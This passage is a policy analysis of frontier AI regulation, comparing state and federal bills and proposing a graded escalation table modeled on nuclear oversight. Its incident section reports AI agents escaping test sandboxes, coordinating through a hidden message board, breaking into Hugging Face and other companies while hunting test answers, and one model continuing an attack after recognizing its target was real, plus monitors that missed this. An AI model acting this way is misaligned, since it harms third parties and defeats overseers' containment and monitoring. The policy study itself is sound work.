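The result of the calculation depends heavily on its inputs. If the number of people could be anything from one to 100, the permitted amount of help varies by a factor of 100. Koessler and colleagues regard estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable for now, and worry that strict risk limits would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not as the only basis for a strict rule. They think stating an acceptable risk in advance is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to decide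 that a risk is tolerable once it has a finished model to sell.

California's AI law, SB 53, and a proposed federal bill both specify how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not how likely that harm must be. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The July text of the federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), uses the same numbers. Somebody still has to judge whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 51 deaths is "material".

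### Wording that departs from its purpose

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock describe one danger of precise drafting, which they call "governance misspecification". A rule uses a proxy to serve some purpose, and it stops working when careless drafting or new technology means the proxy doesn't serve that purpose. They borrowed the idea from AI research, where a system can earn a high score in a way its designers didn't want.

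In US gun law, for example, Congress restricted machine guns, which it defined as weapons that fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun, but the trigger still moves once for every shot. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the definition was based on how the weapon works rather than how fast it fires.

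A compute threshold can fail in the same way when a developer trains a capable model with little compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested avoiding this problem by regulating companies as a whole, based on, for example, how much they spend on AI research. Such a law would still cover a company that spent billions on research and then used what it learned to build a small, powerful model. It could also address risks that arise before any release, such as weak security or a model that the company uses only internally.

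Spending is also an imperfect proxy for danger, because a small company that copied a leader's methods could build a dangerous model on a modest budget, and a large company could move some of its research into another firm. The July FRONTIER Act tries to prevent such transfers from hiding spending by counting what affiliates spent over the previous 36 months, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. It also keeps a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Supporters quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* liked the spending test because it spares smaller developers. A company below both thresholds can still cause harm, but combining them gives a leading developer fewer ways to avoid the rules.

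### Limits on the government's power

In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers this a de facto licensing scheme. Officials already have discretion over frontier models, whether or not Congress passes a law.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for "a rules-based approach" to restricting models. It says the government should have a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing, restricting or prohibiting a model's use if the developer violates clear standards or the model poses substantial risks to public safety. ARI doesn't want the consequences to depend on "political whims". Its proposal would make the procedure predictable, but would remove less discretion than "rules-based" suggests,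 because the government would have to judge which risks are "substantial" and could still reach an arbitrary decision through a clear procedure.

Anthropic gave members of Congress a confidential draft bill that sets numerical thresholds for blocking a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

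This fixed trigger limits when the regulator may act but never requires it to act. Officials could not block a model expected to kill 40 people, and they would not have to block one expected to kill 4,000. Economists who study delegation would recommend such a limit for officials who tend to be too harsh, and Anthropic has some reason to see them that way after its dispute with the Pentagon. But if the government is more likely to be too lenient with a successful national industry, the draft should instead set conditions under which the regulator must act.

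Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. The draft's most serious weakness seems to be the word "imminent". An official would have to show before release that the danger was close, but if a model gives someone the knowledge to make a weapon, the harm may come a year later.

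### Three state laws, three federal texts and one outline

The state law details come from SB 53 itself, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and a July 2026 guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the federal texts on December 4. The last row covers part of an outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

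| Law or proposal | Trigger | Response | Is it mandatory? | Who decides? | How can the trigger change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training a model with over 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | The company's duties are; a fine of up to $1 million per violation is not | The company sets its own risk thresholds; the attorney general decides whether to sue | The legislature can amend it, with yearly advice from a state department |
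| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A frontier developer has over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The company's duties are; a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation is not | The company writes the framework; state officials enforce the law | The legislature can amend it |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A company is a large frontier developer | Independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit is | An independent auditor | The legislature can amend it |
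| FRONTIER Act, revised bill | In the July text, over 10^26 operations, with more duties as AI spending rises | Assessment by private verifiers; possible block on a dangerous model | The assessment is; the block is not | Verifiers assess; the Commerce Department can block | Congress can change the number; in the July text, Commerce defines a "substantial modification" |
| MONITOR Act, bill | A developer wants to release an advanced model | No release without approval | The need for approval is; the verdict is open | A regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on private verifiers | Congress can amend it |
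| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | A developer wants to use or release a frontier model | Government tests and safety standards; possible block | The tests and standards are; the block is not | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block | The government can revise its safety standards |
| Amodei's outline | A model is much stronger than earlier ones | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next | Yes, if Congress enacts it | Whoever judges that the model is "much stronger" | The eventual law would have to settle this |

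The state laws mainly require companies to explain what they do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around publishing and carrying out safety frameworks. New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor's amendments removed the ban. The ban would have left the trigger to judgment and fixed the response, much like the mine inspector's duty to clear people out of danger.

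A 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws specifically about AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned its frontier oversight provisions into the FRONTIER Act. ARI complained that the July bill would override state laws immediately, although the private verifiers it relied on would take years to establish.

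None of the three federal texts now overrides stronger state laws. This makes a badly chosen federal trigger less dangerous, because a state can still cover a model or company the trigger misses. But developers would have to follow several sets of rules. For example, a company could have to report the same accident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

### California enforces companies' own thresholds

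SB 53 partly resembles an escalation rule. A large developer must write a framework that defines the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may set several levels. The developer must also explain how it will reduce the risk and how it will decide, before release, whether its measures are adequate. The state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its own framework.

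Suppose a developer's framework promises to give any model that passes a certain biology test stronger protection against theft before release. If a model passes and the developer releases it without the protection, the attorney general can sue, so a voluntary if-then commitment becomes one that a court can enforce. The company knows its models best and supplies both the trigger and the response, which fits Schuett and colleagues' assumptions well. California officials didn't have to choose the test or know which protection would work.

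But SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state and the public can then see what the company has abandoned and why, but the old commitment no longer binds it. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law would have allowed this even if the promise had been part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework.

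The law may also encourage companies to promise less. A developer that sets an exact threshold and fails to follow it risks a penalty, while a violation is harder to prove against one that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Competition for staff and customers could encourage clearer promises, because a vague framework looks bad beside a clear one. The $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and an even smaller share for the largest developers, which would probably worry more about the lawsuit and the publicity.

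### The SAFE AI Act lets officials write the rules later

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to December 2. The proposal is the only one of the three federal texts with a Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest.

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them to customers or their own staff, so the law would also cover models the public never sees. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an additional emergency power for models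 that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

Unlike a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger, the Commerce Secretary wouldn't have to use this power. The Secretary could find that a model was dangerous and still lawfully leave it on the market, perhaps to avoid trouble from a popular company or the president.

The draft would also let CAISI limit the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building new models, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The draft sets none of these bounds itself, so Congress would authorize limits and leave CAISI to decide what they should be.

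This makes a bad threshold easier to correct. If a test became useless within a year, CAISI could replace it without waiting for Congress. But a company can't learn from the statute what will happen to its next model, and a new administration could loosen the standards without a vote. Jacobs says the bill would adapt as the technology changes so that Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise, but the bill would make their safety depend heavily on an agency's judgment.

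The order in which the powers take effect is also a problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would hold its most severe power without most of the tests and standards meant to guide its use. A developer releasing two major models a year would release three in that time.

The draft does contain one consequence that no regulator could waive: developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital could sue regardless of the Commerce Department's view. But liability depends on someone who has suffered harm being able to trace it, so it works better for a break-in than for an attack that kills the victims or destroys the evidence. The Institute for Security and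 Technology noted that its federal blueprint left liability as a single principle, which lawmakers would still have to turn into a workable standard.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people setting the pace. It would require a wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor. This wait is the closest that any of these proposals comes to a fixed response, because it would apply without proof that the model was dangerous.

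A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. If each generation can start only after the last one has finished its wait, the number per year is

*365 ÷ (days to build + days waiting)*

| Days to build a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

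The building times are invented. No matter how short they become, a 60-day wait would limit a developer to about six model generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the developer could keep working with older models and its own staff during the wait.

The trigger is hard to define. Suppose the law defined "much stronger" as twice as capable as the last model, on some agreed measure. A developer could build three models, each 1.9 times as capable as the one before. The third would be almost seven times as capable as the starting point, and none would have triggered a wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. They would still need an agreed measure, and METR's attempt to judge whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed suggests that one is hard to find.

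Critics disagree about whether the plan does too little or too much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called it a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". A wait would delay the leading companies, which makes capture a less obvious explanation, but the plan could still protect them if smaller competitors found its other requirements harder to meet.

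### Nothing quite like the action matrix

Suppose a company's model escapes its test environment three times in a year and hurts nobody. Under SB 53, the company might not have to report any of the escapes. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It counts a harmless escape only in narrower circumstances, such as when the model deceives its developer to get around controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act has four kinds of reportable incident, three of which don't require harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under that act, the company might have to report each escape within 72 hours.

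The AI laws and bills are much less clear about what would happen after the third report. A nuclear plant operator can look up in advance what will follow a third White input, but none of the AI laws or bills appears to set out a similar series of steps. Officials could ask questions after the first escape and block the model after the third, block it after the first, or do nothing.

Some of the texts sort companies into tiers, mostly by size. The July FRONTIER Act adds duties as a developer's spending rises, regardless of its safety record. The action matrix instead sorts plants by performance. The EU's AI Act follows the American pattern. It imposes stricter duties above a compute threshold and lets the European Commission choose among responses, up to withdrawing a model from the market.

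Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act fixes what happens if officials do nothing, which the other federal texts leave open. The bill would keep an advanced model off the market until the government approved it, whereas under an emergency power the model would be released unless officials acted to stop it. NRC officials let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running because they couldn't prove that it was leaking, but a licensing law would have put the burden of proof on the operator. The drawback is that a slow or hostile office could hold up harmless models indefinitely without having to give a reason that a court could review.

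Lawmakers have sensible reasons to avoid a full set of graded responses for now. The NRC had years of plant data and an accepted way to rate a faulty valve, whereas AI researchers have no agreed scale for rating one escape White and another Yellow. Congress could still tell an agency to develop such a scale. The July FRONTIER Act left a great deal to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it created in a single line of its definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Under Secretary would have written the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and decided which changes to a model count as substantial. The regulations also had to specify when corrective action or the loss of a license becomes mandatory, but only for the private verifiers, not for the companies building the models.

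## Can fixed rules and judgment be combined for frontier AI?

Congress could give an AI regulator a table of graded responses without making every response automatic. The NRC's action matrix already leaves room for judgment, and the agency's manual says its contents "do not restrict the NRC from taking any necessary actions" under the Atomic Energy Act. Legislators can combine fixed rules with discretion in at least five ways, all of which can fail.

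### Five combinations

A legislature can set a minimum response and let officials do more. For example, if a model breaks out of its test environment, the regulator might have to inspect the company but could also order it to stop testing. In theory, this works well when officials tend to be too lenient. But the minimum may become the normal response, because officials can obey the law by doing only the minimum and have to defend any decision to go further.

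Another option is a presumption that the developer may rebut. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high impact capabilities", but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. OpenAI adopted a much faster version for its own staff after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts about a model should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

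A presumption is most useful when the evidence is unclear, because it settles in advance what happens if neither side can prove its case. It works badly when the developer has nearly all the evidence and the regulator can't check it. If officials accept every rebuttal, crossing the threshold only creates paperwork.

Legislators can also set the trigger for an investigation and leave the remedy to regulators. This suits AI because the right remedy depends on the cause. A badly configured test needs a different remedy from a model that doesn't follow its instructions. But officials can investigate for months and then choose a mild remedy, as bank regulators often did when they had discretion. A deadline for choosing a remedy would help prevent delay, but it can't ensure a good choice.

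A regulator can depart openly from its escalation table by publishing each deviation with a named official's signature. Officials can avoid this procedure by underrating a problem or by defining the normal response broadly. The NRC counts an action as a deviation only if it falls outside the range of actions listed in the plant's column, so a wider range means fewer deviations to explain.

Finally, a rule can make its metric expire unless the regulator renews it. US export controls on supercomputers show why this might be needed. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining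 "Frontier Model"*. An expiry date would have forced officials to reconsider the metric as well as the threshold. But if they had let the metric lapse without replacing it, there would have been no controls at all.

### Planning to change the rules

Expiry dates are one tool of planned adaptive regulation, in which a government commits from the start to revisit a rule and to collect the evidence it will need. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation for examples. Interest has since spread to newer technologies. A 2016 conference covered subjects including driverless cars and synthetic biology (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report*, 2018).

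Collecting evidence matters as much as scheduling a review. A regulator that promises to reconsider a capability test in a year, but doesn't record how the models that passed it behaved in use, will have little evidence for judging the test. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends "evidence-seeking" policy for this reason.

Economic theory somewhat supports limits that move. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator that learns about a new technology over time but doesn't know what else the companies know. The best policy in the model combines a fixed tax with a hard limit that the regulator tightens or loosens as its beliefs change. Applied to AI, this would mean always having a firm threshold but moving it as evidence arrives, though a real regulator might also move it because of lobbying.

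Reviews often don't happen, or don't change much. Bennear and Wiener (2021) point out in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that every president since the 1970s has called for agencies to review their old rules, yet progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the goals of a review and the institutions that carry it out. The goal may be to decide whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn lessons for other rules. An agency that wrote a rule may be well placed to improve it but reluctant to find that it was a mistake.

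A legal deadline helps only if somebody enforces it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency has often been late, and outside groups have sued to make it act. An AI metric that expires automatically puts more pressure on the regulator than a duty to review, because the metric lapses if the regulator does nothing.

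### How fast could a US regulator change its table?

The answer depends on whether the table is in a statute, a regulation or internal guidance.

| | Time needed for a change | Whom it binds | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | As long as Congress takes to pass a new law | Companies and the agency | A constitutional challenge |
| Regulation | Several months to several years | Companies and the agency | Lawsuits over the agency's authority, procedure or reasons |
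| Internal guidance | Days to months | Mainly the agency's own staff | Small, unless the agency treats it as binding on companies |

The NRC can amend its action matrix easily because it keeps the matrix in an internal manual. An internal manual is enough because Congress has already given the NRC the power to inspect plants and order shutdowns, and the manual only guides how staff use that power. An AI regulator could publish a similar table right away, but a company could refuse to let its inspectors in unless a statute gave it the power to inspect.

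To change a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take and respond to public comments, publish the final version and wait another 30 to 60 days. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If drafting takes four months, White House review three, comments and revisions nine, and the final wait one, a new threshold would take effect after 17 months. With five developers each releasing two major models a year, about 14 models would come out under the old threshold. By comparison, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went from nearly impossible for frontier models to mostly solved in eight months.

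Agencies can move faster by skipping some or all of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did this in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also speed up a particular kind of rule by shortening the comment period, exempting it from White House review or setting a deadline for finishing it.

A faster rule can still be challenged in court, and the Supreme Court made agency rules harder to defend in 2024 when it ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under Chevron, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means and follow the agency's reading only if it persuades them.

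A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower isn't small. The court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, if a court found that Congress hadn't delegated the definition to the department, it would choose the definition it thought fit the law better.

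An AI statute that required a regulator to restrict "dangerous models" could lead to the same kind of dispute. If the regulator defined a dangerous model as one that scores above 50% on a certain test, a developer could argue that Congress meant something else. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding such questions about AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers her warning somewhat overstated, because Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to define a term and update the definition.

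If Congress authorizes an agency to change only the number in a compute threshold, the agency can't switch to a better metric when compute stops being a useful measure. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 had this problem, since it would have let an agency adjust the compute figure but not the $100 million cost test attached to it. A very broad authorization is also risky, because under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Blocking a leading company's new model could well be one of those decisions.

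The EU's AI Act combines fixed rules with some discretion. The Act is difficult to amend as a whole, but it lets the European Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks as the technology develops.

### What is easy to update is easy to weaken

An agency that can fix a bad threshold within a week can abandon a good one just as quickly. Anthropic did something similar when it narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing the model that would have had to meet it. Thresholds set in a statute would be much harder to weaken this way, but they would probably be out of date before Congress finished debating them.

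Dividing the table among a statute, a regulation and guidance would reduce the problem. Congress could put the levels, the minimum responses and the exception procedure in the statute, because these don't depend on the latest test. The regulation could set the triggers, and the guidance could cover technical details such as how to run a test. An agency could then replace a useless test, but it couldn't remove the minimum response to failing the new one. It could still choose a test that no model fails, so Congress should at least require it to publish how existing models would have scored.

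Congress could also make it easier to tighten a trigger than to loosen it. A stricter trigger might take effect immediately but expire after six months unless the agency completed the normal procedure, while a looser one would have to go through that procedure first. This arrangement is good if leniency is the greater danger, but if officials are more likely to overreact, it would let them impose a poorly considered limit on companies for six months at a time.

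### An illustrative table for frontier AI

The table below shows an invented set of rules that combines all five methods and would apply to developers above some size. Nobody has proposed these exact levels or numbers.

| Level | Trigger | Minimum response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | None of the events below in the past 12 months | Developer reports test results and incidents every quarter | None |
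| 2. Investigation | A model gets out of a closed test environment, or crosses the line on a listed test | Developer reports within 72 hours of finding out; inspectors examine the model and its safeguards | Developer has 14 days to show that it was a false alarm; a named official publishes the decision |
| 3. Restriction | A model enters another organization's systems without permission, or a developer's models get out of closed test environments twice in 12 months | Developer stops using the model until inspectors approve its safeguards; outside investigators see all relevant records | The agency's head may approve a weaker response in a signed, published memo that lapses after 90 days |
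| 4. Halt | Another break-in while the developer is at Level 3, or a model that its developer can't stop | Developer shuts the model down and needs approval to release a successor | As for Level 3, but the agency's head must tell Congress first, and the memo lapses after 30 days |

Officials could do more than the minimum if they published their reasons. Each listed test would expire after a year unless the regulator showed that it still separated more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. If a test expired with no replacement, every new frontier model would go to Level 2, so that neither the regulator nor the companies could gain by letting a test expire.

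### Models that broke into real companies

In 2026, models from several developers got into real organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The most serious case involved OpenAI, which was training and testing models in closed environments whose only link to the outside was a service for downloading software packages. On May 12, an AI agent, meaning a copy of a model working on its own task, left a note in that service asking other agents for help. On May 26, an agent used the service to reach the internet.

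An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand its significance. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt their message board.

On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

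Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that three Claude models had broken into three organizations. The models had all been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing contractor, Irregular, had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. An internal research model stopped once it realized its target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

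Meta reported a similar break-in, again after a mistake by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies in May by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials, but Google did not confirm this until September 18, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

The developers disagreed about what had gone wrong. At first Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that its models were misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Google said Gemini's behavior was not misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). A trigger that depended on this diagnosis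 would have let each company decide whether the trigger applied. The trigger in the illustrative table is the break-in itself, which is much easier to establish.

A strict table could have done badly here. California already had a fixed trigger for reporting, and a state official said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law sets a high bar for harm, and it also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. A strict version of the illustrative table would have caught the break-ins but treated them all alike. Anthropic would have had to withdraw Opus 4.7 from customers as well, even though the company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks.

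Discretion produced a patchy response. California's attorney general opened an investigation even though no threshold required one, but the companies largely decided what the public learned and when. OpenAI let the outside groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its models' behavior, but only for June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta arguing that the country couldn't wait for a more serious incident before setting federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

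Under the combination, the escape on May 26 would have put OpenAI at Level 2 more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Inspectors might have found the message board in June. The second escape, on July 8, would have moved OpenAI to Level 3 three days before the break-in. Outside investigators could then have examined the whole period, including OpenAI's response. The agency's head could have published an exception that let Anthropic keep Opus 4.7 available with its safeguards.

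All of this depends on someone detecting the incident. OpenAI didn't detect the July 8 escape until after the break-in, so Level 3 would have had no effect that day. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, and its first search missed it. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look. If the regulator backdated incidents, as the NRC does with findings, Anthropic could have ended up at Level 4 because it searched so thoroughly.

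The regulator could respond less strongly to incidents that a company finds and reports itself, and could require monitoring. OpenAI thinks the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But new monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

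### A test that every new model passes

Suppose scoring above 50% on a biology test puts a model at Level 2, and every new model scores above 90%. Under a strict table, inspectors have to investigate them all equally. If the office has 1,000 inspector-days a year and ten new models to examine, each model gets 100 days. A better test might show that only three are worrying. The office could then spend 250 days on each of those and about 36 on each of the others.

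Officials with full discretion could ignore the old test. That would be sensible in this case, but they could also dismiss a good test as out of date because its result was inconvenient, and developers would have a strong incentive to encourage them to do so.

Under the combined approach, the test expires because it no longer distinguishes between models. Until the regulator replaces it, every new model still goes to Level 2, so the result is no better than under the strict table. The developers probably know the most about writing a harder test, but they also benefit from one their own models will do well on. A regulator short of staff might renew the old test every year with a paragraph of boilerplate.

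A safety test that every model passes by behaving well is dangerous because it never triggers an escalation. Anthropic didn't learn from its pre-release checks that its models could behave as badly as they did in the 2026 incidents. It had never given the models a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

After the incidents, Anthropic built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The test clearly separates models, so the illustrative table would allow the regulator to renew it. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results mean for real systems. A regulator could easily adopt a test that clearly separates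 models but doesn't measure how they would behave outside it.

### A request to go easy on one company

Suppose a company is at Level 3 after its model broke into a hospital's computers. The company is about to announce a large investment, and a senior White House official asks the regulator to let it release the model anyway.

Under a strict escalation table, the regulator can easily refuse a request for an exception, because nobody at the agency has the power to grant one. It would also have to refuse a request made for a good reason, for example if emergency services already relied on the model and would suffer without it. With full discretion, the regulator could help the emergency services, but it could also grant an exception as a favor after a phone call and describe it as a decision about priorities.

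The combination lets the agency's head agree, but only in a signed public memo that lapses after 90 days. Publication makes it harder to agree for a poor reason, such as the company being about to announce an investment. The fixed minimum may also make it easier to challenge the agency's inaction in court. American judges usually won't review an agency's decision not to act, but they are more willing to do so when a statute specifies what the agency must do. The challenger would still need the right to sue, which a member of the public who fears a future accident may not have.

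Publication won't stop an agency head who expects to lose their job for refusing. They could sign a vague memo and renew it every 90 days. Congress could limit renewals, but the White House might then press the agency to loosen the trigger for every company, which would be slower and more visible than renewing a memo.

Officials could also avoid the memo by describing the incident differently. They might accept, sometimes correctly, that the hospital had given permission or that the company had never meant the test environment to be closed. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under the illustrative table, that wouldn't count as an escape, but it might count as a break-in, depending on what the model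 did.

The table offers even less protection if the White House wants the regulator to be harsher. Officials may exceed the minimum at any level if they publish a reason, and they can usually find one. Congress could also set a maximum response for each level, but officials might then be unable to stop a danger that nobody had thought to list.
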